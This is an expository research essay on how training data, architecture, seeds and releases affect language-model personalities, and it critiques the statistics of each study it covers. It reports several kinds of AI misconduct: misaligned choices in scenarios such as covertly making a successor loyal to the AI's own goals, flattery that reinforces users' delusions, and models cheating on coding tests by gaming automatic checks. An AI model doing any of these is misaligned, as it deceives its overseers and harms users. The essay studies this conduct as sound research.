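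A researcher can avoid this problem by changing the training data and keeping the architecture, changing the architecture and keeping the data, or changing only the random seed. Changing only the seed shows how much models can differ with the same data and architecture.

### Changing the data and keeping the architecture

The most thorough experiment of the first kind is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They wanted to know whether a model behaves worse as an AI assistant because it has read so much about AIs behaving badly. They compared four models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The training text differed only in what it contained about AI:

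- The unfiltered version was ordinary web text.
- For the filtered version, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. This flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with more text from the rest.
- Another version was unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose harmful actions, making up about 1% of the total.
- The last was unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs that consider such actions and decide against them.

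The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals. The prompt told the model that it was an AI, so the answers show how the model expects that character to behave. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. They asked each question in eight formats, with both orders of the options. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices:

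| Training text | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| With documents about harmful AIs | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| With documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The positive documents had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios none of them described. It also lasted through post-training, which was identical for all four models. The last column comes from tests with a system prompt that called the model a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". Without any system prompt, the rates were 35% for the unfiltered model and 13% for the one with positive documents.

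Because architecture and size were the same, they can't explain these gaps. The content of the documents probably does, but adding documents also changes other things, such as style, since other language models wrote the synthetic texts. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two models with added documents, which received similar amounts of synthetic text and differed only in how the AI in those texts behaved. This is similar to comparing two opposite personas. The base versions of these two models chose the misaligned action 51% and 9% of the time.

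The model trained on text about harmful AIs had the highest rate before post-training but a lower rate than the unfiltered model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Pretraining data may not shift the finished assistant in the same direction as the base model.

The timing of training data also matters. When the researchers added the harmful-AI documents only in the last 9% or the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42% and 43% of the time, respectively. That was twice as often as the model trained on such documents throughout, even though these models trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. "The same data" should therefore mean the same documents in the same order, because models trained on similar text at different stages can turn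 out quite different.

### What the data did to personality

An appendix reports the same models' results on the TRAIT scenarios, which they again answered as an AI. Tice and colleagues found "minimal differences" between the base models on the Big Five. They conclude that documents about AIs in high-stakes situations may have a narrow effect on general personality.

The Dark Triad results changed more, but they are hard to interpret. According to the appendix text, positive documents lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy relative to both the unfiltered model and the model trained on documents about harmful AIs, but a figure caption attributes the lowest scores to a filtered model trained on harmful-AI documents. The filtered model scored higher on the dark traits than the unfiltered one, though it made fewer misaligned choices. The researchers' explanation is that its training data included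 too little about AI for it to learn how an AI should answer, which pushed its scores toward chance. Random guessing on TRAIT gives a psychopathy score of 50%, well above a typical assistant's.

Post-training removed most of the effect on the dark traits. Psychopathy remained somewhat higher in the unfiltered model and in the one with harmful-AI documents, but the researchers call this inconclusive.

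So a change in data that shifted misaligned choices by 36 percentage points left the Big Five almost unchanged. Pretraining data could still influence the Big Five more than this result suggests. The added documents were about power and deception, and documents about sociable or anxious characters might well have moved extraversion or neuroticism. The experiment shows that we can't assume data that affects one measure will also affect another.

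The researchers also added stories about a virtuous entity with an unusual name to one model's training text, then told the model that it was that entity. It made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, which they take as some evidence that pretraining can shape characters other than the AI assistant. But this model had trained on filtered text, and filtering alone had lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% in the main experiment, so the right baseline would have been a filtered model without the stories.

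### Further pretraining on different subjects

A less expensive method is to train one finished base model further on different kinds of text. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, did this with Llama 3 8B. They made 11 versions with names such as "legal analyst" (court documents), "literary classicist" (old books) and "health advisor" (medical papers and Wikipedia). They trained each version on the same amount of text, about 68.6 million tokens, so quantity can't explain the differences between them. All 11 versions then answered a Big Five questionnaire with 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5.

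The scores did differ:

| Trait | Original Llama | Lowest version | Highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (legal analyst) | 3.27 (health advisor) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (cultural scholar) | 3.46 (health advisor) |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two versions) | 3.16 (two versions) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (legal analyst) | 3.14 (scientific mathematician) |
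| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (literary classicist) | 3.15 (health advisor) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure to different subjects gives models stable and distinct personalities. The table is weak evidence for that, because all the scores are close to the middle of the scale. A model that picked one of the five answers at random would average 3.0 on every trait, with a standard deviation of 1.41 across items. The original Llama's scores look much like random guessing, with averages of 3.07 to 3.33 and standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44.

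Chance also accounts for some of the spread between versions. If each trait has about 200 items and answers vary independently, the standard error of a trait score is about 0.09, and the highest and lowest of 11 identical models would typically be about 0.3 apart. The observed range was 0.28 for agreeableness and 0.25 for extraversion, but 0.53 for conscientiousness. The text may therefore have had a real effect on conscientiousness, but the other two traits show no sign of an effect beyond item noise.

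The study also has no control version trained further on ordinary mixed text. All 11 versions scored lower on extraversion than the original Llama, including those trained on business emails and online discussions, so further training of any kind may have lowered the scores. A control version would serve the same purpose as a placebo persona in a prompting study.

The paper also attributes particular traits to the language of each source. For example, it explains the mathematician's agreeableness by the way mathematical writing addresses the reader as "we". It calls the link causal, but the 11 collections differ in subject, vocabulary, sentence length and much else, and the researchers didn't vary any of these separately. They could test the explanation by rewriting the mathematical texts without "we" and training another version on them.

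Continued pretraining also differs from pretraining from scratch because it measures the effect of the text a model is trained on last. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices to 9% when they appeared throughout training, and to 1% when they appeared only at the end. An effect from continued pretraining may therefore be larger than the effect the same text would have had earlier in training.

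### Changing the architecture and keeping the data

The reverse design requires models with different architectures that were trained on the same text. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 such models. Six were transformers with 160 million parameters, six were Mamba models (a state-space design) with 130 million, and six were RWKV models (a modern recurrent network that, like Mamba, carries a summary of the text forward) with 169 million. All 18 used the same tokenizer and were trained on about two billion tokens of web text.

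The researchers trained one model of each architecture with each of six seeds. Models with the same seed were trained on the same sequences at the same steps, so the architectures can be compared in matched sets of three. The match is incomplete because a transformer and a Mamba model have different parameters, so a seed can't give them the same starting weights.

Michaelov and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From training step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' log probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, both between seeds and between architectures. The models also learned in the same order. Their predictions at first mostly followed word frequency, then which words tend to come after the previous word, and then which tend to come after the previous two, three and four. After the earliest steps, word frequency,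 five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained at least half of the variation in predictions, and up to 98%.

The researchers suggest that next-word prediction may shape these phases more than the network's design does. This makes it less likely that architecture has a large general effect on what a model learns from its text, but for several reasons it doesn't rule out an effect on personality traits.

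A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance unshared. Most of the agreement concerns things that every language model must learn, such as that "the" is a common word. Two models that predict ordinary sentences almost identically could still differ in the balance between "agree" and "disagree" after a few hundred questions, and a trait score may depend on that balance. The 0.93 is also a lower bound for comparisons both between architectures and between seeds, so it doesn't show whether architectures differ more than seeds do.

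The models were also very small and had no post-training, so they probably couldn't play a character well enough for it to be measurable. Responsiveness to a persona prompt may depend on abilities that only appear in larger models, such as keeping track of a description given hundreds of words earlier. A state-space model might differ from a transformer here, because it can't look back at the prompt and relies on a compressed summary of it. If that summary loses detail, the persona could fade faster over a long conversation. This is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test with suitable models.

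Larger models with unusual architectures exist, but their training data usually differs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7B model that mixes attention with recurrent layers against Falcon Mamba, which has no attention. The two are closely matched in parameters and number of training tokens, and the hybrid did better on all the averaged benchmark results. But they come from different developers, and matching the number of tokens doesn't mean they were trained on the same data. OLMo-3 7B, a transformer from the hybrid's developer, might be a better comparison if the two training sets turn out to match. The published comparisons measure ability and don't include personality.

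### Changing only the seed

Both of the designs above need an estimate of how much scores vary between training runs with the same data and architecture. If two such runs can differ by five points, a five-point difference between two architectures is weak evidence that architecture affects the score.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the most detailed public set of repeated runs. They extended an existing family of transformers so that each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, had ten versions. The ten versions differ only in the seed.

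Average accuracy on standard tests was mostly stable from seed to seed. Only two of the 50 models were clear outliers, both of the largest size, and both had suffered sudden jumps in error during training. Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would by chance. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. For four-option questions with 25% chance agreement, this means that models trained from two different seeds give the same answer only 62.5% of the time. Two models can therefore have the same average score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. If personality tests behave similarly, differences on single items or narrow facets are much more likely to come from the seed than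 differences in a broad trait are.

The effect of the seed may also depend on model size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far the word predictions of models trained with different seeds diverge during training. Late in training, the predictions of larger models grew more similar again, while those of smaller models never did. Seed variation measured in small models may therefore overstate the variation in large ones, so a researcher would ideally repeat the runs at the size under study.

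### Seeds against data

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, put the effects of seeds and data side by side. They tested social stereotypes rather than personality. For each pair of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, they recorded which the model found more probable. A score of 50% means no overall preference for the stereotype. They tested ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias model, and 25 models with about one billion parameters that differed in their mix of training data. These are the standard deviations, in percentage points, on the benchmark CrowS-Pairs:

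| Type of stereotype | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 data mixes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| Gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| Religion | 1.74 | 2.93 |
| Race or colour | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Disability | 3.91 | 3.08 |
| Physical appearance | 5.91 | 3.93 |

Overall, data made more difference than the seed, but not by much. Each data mix had only one training run, so the variation between mixes includes some seed noise:

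$$\sigma^2_{\text{between mixes}} = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$$

If seed noise were the same in both sets of models, it would account for $1.21^2 / 1.77^2$, or 47%, of the variance between data mixes. For gender it would account for only 23%, so the data mix clearly matters. For physical appearance, results varied more between seeds than between data mixes. These shares are rough because the two sets of models differ in size, data and architecture. A proper comparison would need several seeds trained on every data mix.

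The large figure for physical appearance is probably due to the test's small size. The scores are all multiples of 1/72, so this category seems to have 72 sentence pairs. If each model chose between the sentences by tossing a slightly weighted coin, the standard deviation across models would be about 5.8 points, almost exactly what Yahia and colleagues found. This fits van der Wal and colleagues' view that the large variation in their gender-bias scores reflects unreliable tests rather than real differences between seeds.

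A researcher can check whether the seeds really differ in the trait by splitting the items into two halves and scoring each seed on both. If the seeds that score high on one half also score high on the other, the trait differences are real. If not, most of the variation is item noise, which a longer test would reduce.

### How large a difference has to be

Let $s$ be the standard deviation across seeds. If each of two conditions has $k$ training runs, the difference between their averages has to exceed roughly

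$$t \cdot s \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Here $t$ is the usual critical value, about 2.3 when $s$ comes from ten seeds. With one run per condition, the threshold is 3.2 times $s$. With five runs each, it falls to about 1.4 times $s$.

For the overall CrowS-Pairs score, where $s$ is 1.21, the threshold for a difference between two single runs is about 3.9 points. Yahia and colleagues report that keeping only the highest-quality tenth of the documents raised the score by 3.70 points with one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 points with another. They infer that the effect of filtering depends on the text, but neither change reaches the threshold. The gap between the two changes is 5.55 points, which only just passes the higher threshold of about 5.5 for a comparison involving four training runs. Because it is also one of many comparisons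 in the study, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The same reasoning helps with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the cost of training limited Tice and colleagues to one seed per condition. Their error bars show variation between prompt formats, not between training runs, so $s$ is unknown for their test. But for chance to explain the drop from 45% to 9%, $s$ would have to exceed 11 points, which seems very unlikely. They also trained five other models with the positive documents, varying the filtering and the timing, and all of them chose the misaligned action less than 7% of the time before post-training. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, because chance could produce it if $s$ were about two points.

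### The experiment on architecture and personas

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of architecture on how a model expresses a persona. The experiments that vary training data hold architecture fixed, and the one that varies architecture measures word prediction rather than personality. There is no direct evidence yet that a model has a certain personality because it is a transformer or because of its attention mechanism.

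The missing experiment would combine parts of those that exist. A researcher would train a transformer and a state-space model on the same sequences with, say, six shared seeds, give all 12 models the same post-training, and then measure each model's responsiveness to the same personas. For each seed $j$, the quantity of interest is

$$D_j = r_{\text{transformer},\,j} - r_{\text{state-space},\,j}$$

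where $r$ is responsiveness. If the average of the six values of $D_j$ is large compared with their standard error, architecture affects responsiveness for that training text. Repeating the experiment on a second body of text would show whether the effect depends on the data.

Training a 6.9B model from start to finish cost Tice and colleagues about $35,000, so 12 models of that size would cost around $420,000. Models with one or two billion parameters would be far cheaper, but a pilot study should first confirm that they can follow a persona at all.

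The researcher would also have to decide what counts as a fair comparison, because one architecture may learn more than the other from the same text, and a more capable model may respond more strongly to any prompt. The difference in responsiveness would then be a real effect of architecture, but extra training could perhaps remove it. Comparing the models again at checkpoints where they predict text equally well would help to tell whether anything else is involved. Tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture is also fairer than using one value for both, since a value that suits a transformer may be a poor choice for a state-space model.

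Even a clear result would be of little use for most of the comparisons people want to make. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B are both transformers, and their architectures differ only in details such as how attention handles long texts. To find out whether those details affect agreeableness, someone would have to train two transformers that differ in nothing else.

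## What can be concluded about closed models

Only the company behind a commercial model can train a second version that differs in one respect. Outsiders can only send text to a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol and read the reply. They don't know its training data, architecture or size, and they can't get its base checkpoint. They therefore can't use matched checkpoints, cross-tuning, repeated training with different seeds or activation steering.

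### One name, several models

Testers may not know which model they are testing. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in October 2025, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, the interface that programs use. A simulated user talked for 20 turns about conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded the replies. For ChatGPT-4o, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. For ChatGPT-5, they were more intense in the app, though the gap was smaller. OpenAI offers these API versions so that people can evaluate what the app does, but the app may add hidden instructions, filters or a router that passes sensitive messages to another model.

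The API version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025 it showed about ten times more harmful than helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had reversed. A different team ran the August test, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in the testing setup probably doesn't explain the reversal. The API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", contains no date, and OpenAI can change the model behind it.

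A result for a closed model is hard to interpret without the version's date, because the provider can change the model while keeping its name. During the research for *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Google replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. The June 2025 release tried to persuade users on some of the most extreme topics about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier previews did.

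Results also depend on settings, especially whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. The model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on they looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Testers could miss a difference like this if a provider doesn't let them switch reasoning off.

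### What outside testers can still control

Most of the controls on prompts and questionnaires work through an API. Each supports a limited conclusion:

| Control | What it can show about two closed models |
|---|---|
| Crossed personas | Whether one responds more than the other across a stated set of personas |
| Placebo text | How much of a change comes from the persona's content rather than from added text |
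| Paraphrases | Whether the gap survives rewording |
| Balanced items | Whether the gap is in the trait estimate or in the response bias, which proprietary models also have |
| Repeated runs of a dated version | How large a gap can arise by chance |
| Successive releases | Whether something the company changed altered the score |

None of these can separate training data from architecture, not even a crossed design such as EigenBench.

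Repeated runs are cheap and can change a conclusion considerably. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) compares how much a persona's Big Five scores change after a life event with how much they change in a retest where nothing happened. GPT-5.5's scores changed by an average of 0.100 points after an event and a period of reflection, and by 0.064 in the retest, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect could be noise. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 0.144 and 0.080.

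*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) finds that induced personas can drift back toward each model's own default over 100 turns of conversation. A cold persona became warmer in all three models tested, while Gemini 2.5 Flash maintained a sarcastic persona better than the DeepSeek and GPT models did. Measuring this drift helps describe how strong a model's default is without access to the network, but it doesn't show where the default came from.

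A judge model's bias is less of a problem when comparing releases of one assistant than when comparing assistants from different companies. Kaplan points out that the bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison if it stays the same. That assumption is more plausible for two versions of one assistant than for two assistants with different writing styles, which may affect the judge differently.

### Nine models and 144 traits

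*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared the default personalities of nine models in March 2026 without using questionnaires. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity-Mini. In each trial, a system prompt named two traits from a list of 144 and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a user's message, and a judge model decided which trait it had chosen.

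Each model went through 10,256 trials, about one for every possible pair of traits. The researchers turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. They used the base version of GLM-4.5 Air as the judge, to avoid the preferences that post-training gives an assistant.

Trait rankings were similar across models, with an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.763 over the 36 pairs of models. The correlation was lowest for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini (0.636) and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (0.906). Traits such as "structured", "systematic" and "precise" ranked near the top, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom 15 for every model.

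Krishna and colleagues also report that the models agree at the extremes and diverge in the middle, on traits such as "poetic" and "playful". They suggest that these middle traits give a model its personality. But rankings tend to produce this pattern regardless. A trait near the top for every model has little room to vary, while traits in the middle, where scores are close together, can change places after a small change in score.

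A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Write each trait's score as $x = t + e$, where $t$ is common to all models and $e$ is specific to one. Let both be normally distributed, with $e$ equally variable for every trait, and choose the variances to give an average correlation of 0.763. The ranks would then have about these standard deviations across nine models:

| Average rank of trait | Observed | Expected with equal disagreement |
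|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | 11 |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | 19 |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | 22 |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | 15 |

The models may agree slightly more than expected on the top traits, but the pattern is otherwise what would appear if they disagreed equally about every trait. The models agree more closely on the top traits than on the bottom ones, which the researchers also take as support for the idea that training amplifies traits better than it suppresses them. But equal disagreement would produce a similar asymmetry, because the bottom group has more than twice as many traits and reaches further into the middle. Better evidence that style matters is that the Grok, Qwen and Ministral models scored higher than the others on creative traits as a group.

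### Preference or skill

The method measures a default by instructing the model to adopt a trait, so it mixes what the model prefers with what it can express. Let $q$ be how often a model chooses trait A over trait B, $a$ how often the judge recognises A when the model has chosen it, and $b$ the same for B. Then

$$P(\text{judge names A}) = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

Suppose a model chooses "playful" and "precise" equally often ($q = 0.5$), but the judge recognises its playfulness only 60% of the time and its precision 90% of the time. The judge will name "playful" in 35% of trials, so the model will seem to choose "precise" more often. Assistants usually write in a structured way, so a failed attempt at almost any other trait may look "structured". Researchers could check for these errors by assigning each trait on its own and measuring how often the judge recognises it.

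The judge may also create some of the agreement. If GLM-4.5 Air tends to label any tidy answer "systematic", that trait will rank highly for all nine models. A base model avoids some of an assistant's biases but can still have its own, a risk Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a second judge from another model family, along with human raters, would show how much of the 0.763 depends on this judge.

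If the convergence is real, it could come from similar post-training goals or similar pretraining text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, provide some evidence that pretraining text contributes. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instruction examples, which contained no requests for metaphors, and 30 examples that taught it a format for metaphors, none of them about time. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model tended to compare time to a river. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still chose a river in 48% of its responses. The preference for rivers apparently came from pretraining.

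Fine-tuning can introduce such preferences, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify them. In their own results, five to seven copies of an unusual metaphor were enough to teach it, and full post-training repeats what it teaches far more often than that. Metaphors are also very different from personality traits, so similar post-training goals remain at least as plausible an explanation for the convergence between companies.

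### What GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 can show

Krishna and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-4o. Comparing it with GPT-5.1 holds the developer constant, and probably some of the data and methods too. The two rankings correlated at 0.831, but some traits moved a long way:

| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

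GPT-5.1's ranking was closer to Claude Haiku 4.5's than to its own predecessor's, so by this measure, a model's developer is a poor guide to its default personality.

Krishna and colleagues attribute the changes to mid-training (extra training between pretraining and post-training) and post-training, because they think it highly likely that the two models share a base. If they do, pretraining and architecture can't explain the changes. But *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), the source they cite, reports only that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o. It doesn't identify GPT-5.1's base.

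Other accounts leave open which base GPT-5.1 was built on. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026) calls that model OpenAI's first since GPT-4.5 with a fully retrained base. This suggests that GPT-5.1 had no new base, but its starting point could have been either GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.5. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* says the models' lineage is secret, and its best guess lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as separate bases. The safe conclusion is that OpenAI changed something between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 that made the default more structured and less poetic.

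### Which identities models prefer

Another experiment, from early 2026, tested 13 models with each of seven identities. A system prompt told the model to identify with, for example, its trained parameters, its character, all its running copies or the whole family of versions. A minimal prompt said only that it was an AI assistant. The model then rated how it would feel about switching to each of the other identities.

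This design separates how attractive an identity is to a model from the effect of already having one. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max, the identity offered explained 50–55% of the variance in ratings. For Grok 4.1 Fast and o3, the identity assigned by the prompt explained 47–55%, mostly because both models rated keeping it above switching. In a related test with 15 models, an identity averaged 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2 and a complete rewording of it averaged 0.58, so the ratings depended on meaning rather than wording.

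The differences between releases are harder to explain. GPT-4o rated the "all running copies" identity fairly highly, while GPT-5.2 never chose to keep that identity when assigned it. The experimenters suspect this is a side effect of OpenAI training its later models against personas that encourage users' delusions. The timing fits, but it would also fit any other change between the two models, and outsiders can't test the explanation.

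These ratings are also self-reports, and companies deliberately shape what their models say about themselves. A model may have learned the approved way to describe itself without behaving any differently under the identity it prefers.

### Successive releases in 2026

Some recent comparisons observe models' behaviour instead. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of 80 models at work, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. They used a mixed model to remove the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools. Newer models stated their plans more often ($r = 0.42$ with release date) and used cooperative language, such as "we" and "please", less often ($r = -0.68$). The researchers think training for agent work is the likely cause, but they can't confirm this from their data. The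 models' behavioural scores were almost unrelated to their Big Five self-reports.

Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, include even newer models, though they measure rule-breaking rather than personality. They gave 44 versions from six families the same 20 programming tasks under three levels of pressure. In every task one automatic test contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass all the tests only by cheating. The cheating rate sometimes changed abruptly from one release to the next:

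| Family | Earlier release | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 (June 2026): 80.0% | Opus 5 (July 2026): 1.7% |
| GPT | GPT-6 Sol (September 2026): 56.7% | GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026): 0% |
| Gemini | 3.8 Flash (September 2026): 66.7% | 4 Argon (October 2026): 13.3% |
| Kimi | K3 (July 2026): 95.0% | K3.1 Pro (October 2026): 90.0% |

Model family explained 30.6% of the variation in cheating rates between versions, compared with about 12% expected from random labels. Predicting a version's rate from the other versions in its family reduced the average error only from 26.8 to 23.5 percentage points. A finding about one Claude or GPT model may therefore not hold for the next version.

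Releases often change several things at once. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, for instance, belong to different size tiers. Size alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the small, medium and large Claude 5.5 models all cheated in 0% of trials. There is also a hint about pretraining in the GPT series. Cheating rose from 86.7% to 100% with GPT-5.5, which had a new base if The Next Web is right, and fell sharply only with GPT-6 Sol. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Sol had another new base, and Ozer and colleagues rightly leave the cause open.

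A personality study could use the same design, giving each new release the same personas, placebo texts and balanced items as its predecessor, on the same days and with the same reasoning setting. Researchers should keep the full responses so that they can apply a new judge later. They should also test both versions while both are available, because providers withdraw old models quickly. Two of the 46 versions that Ozer and colleagues planned to test were gone before the study began.
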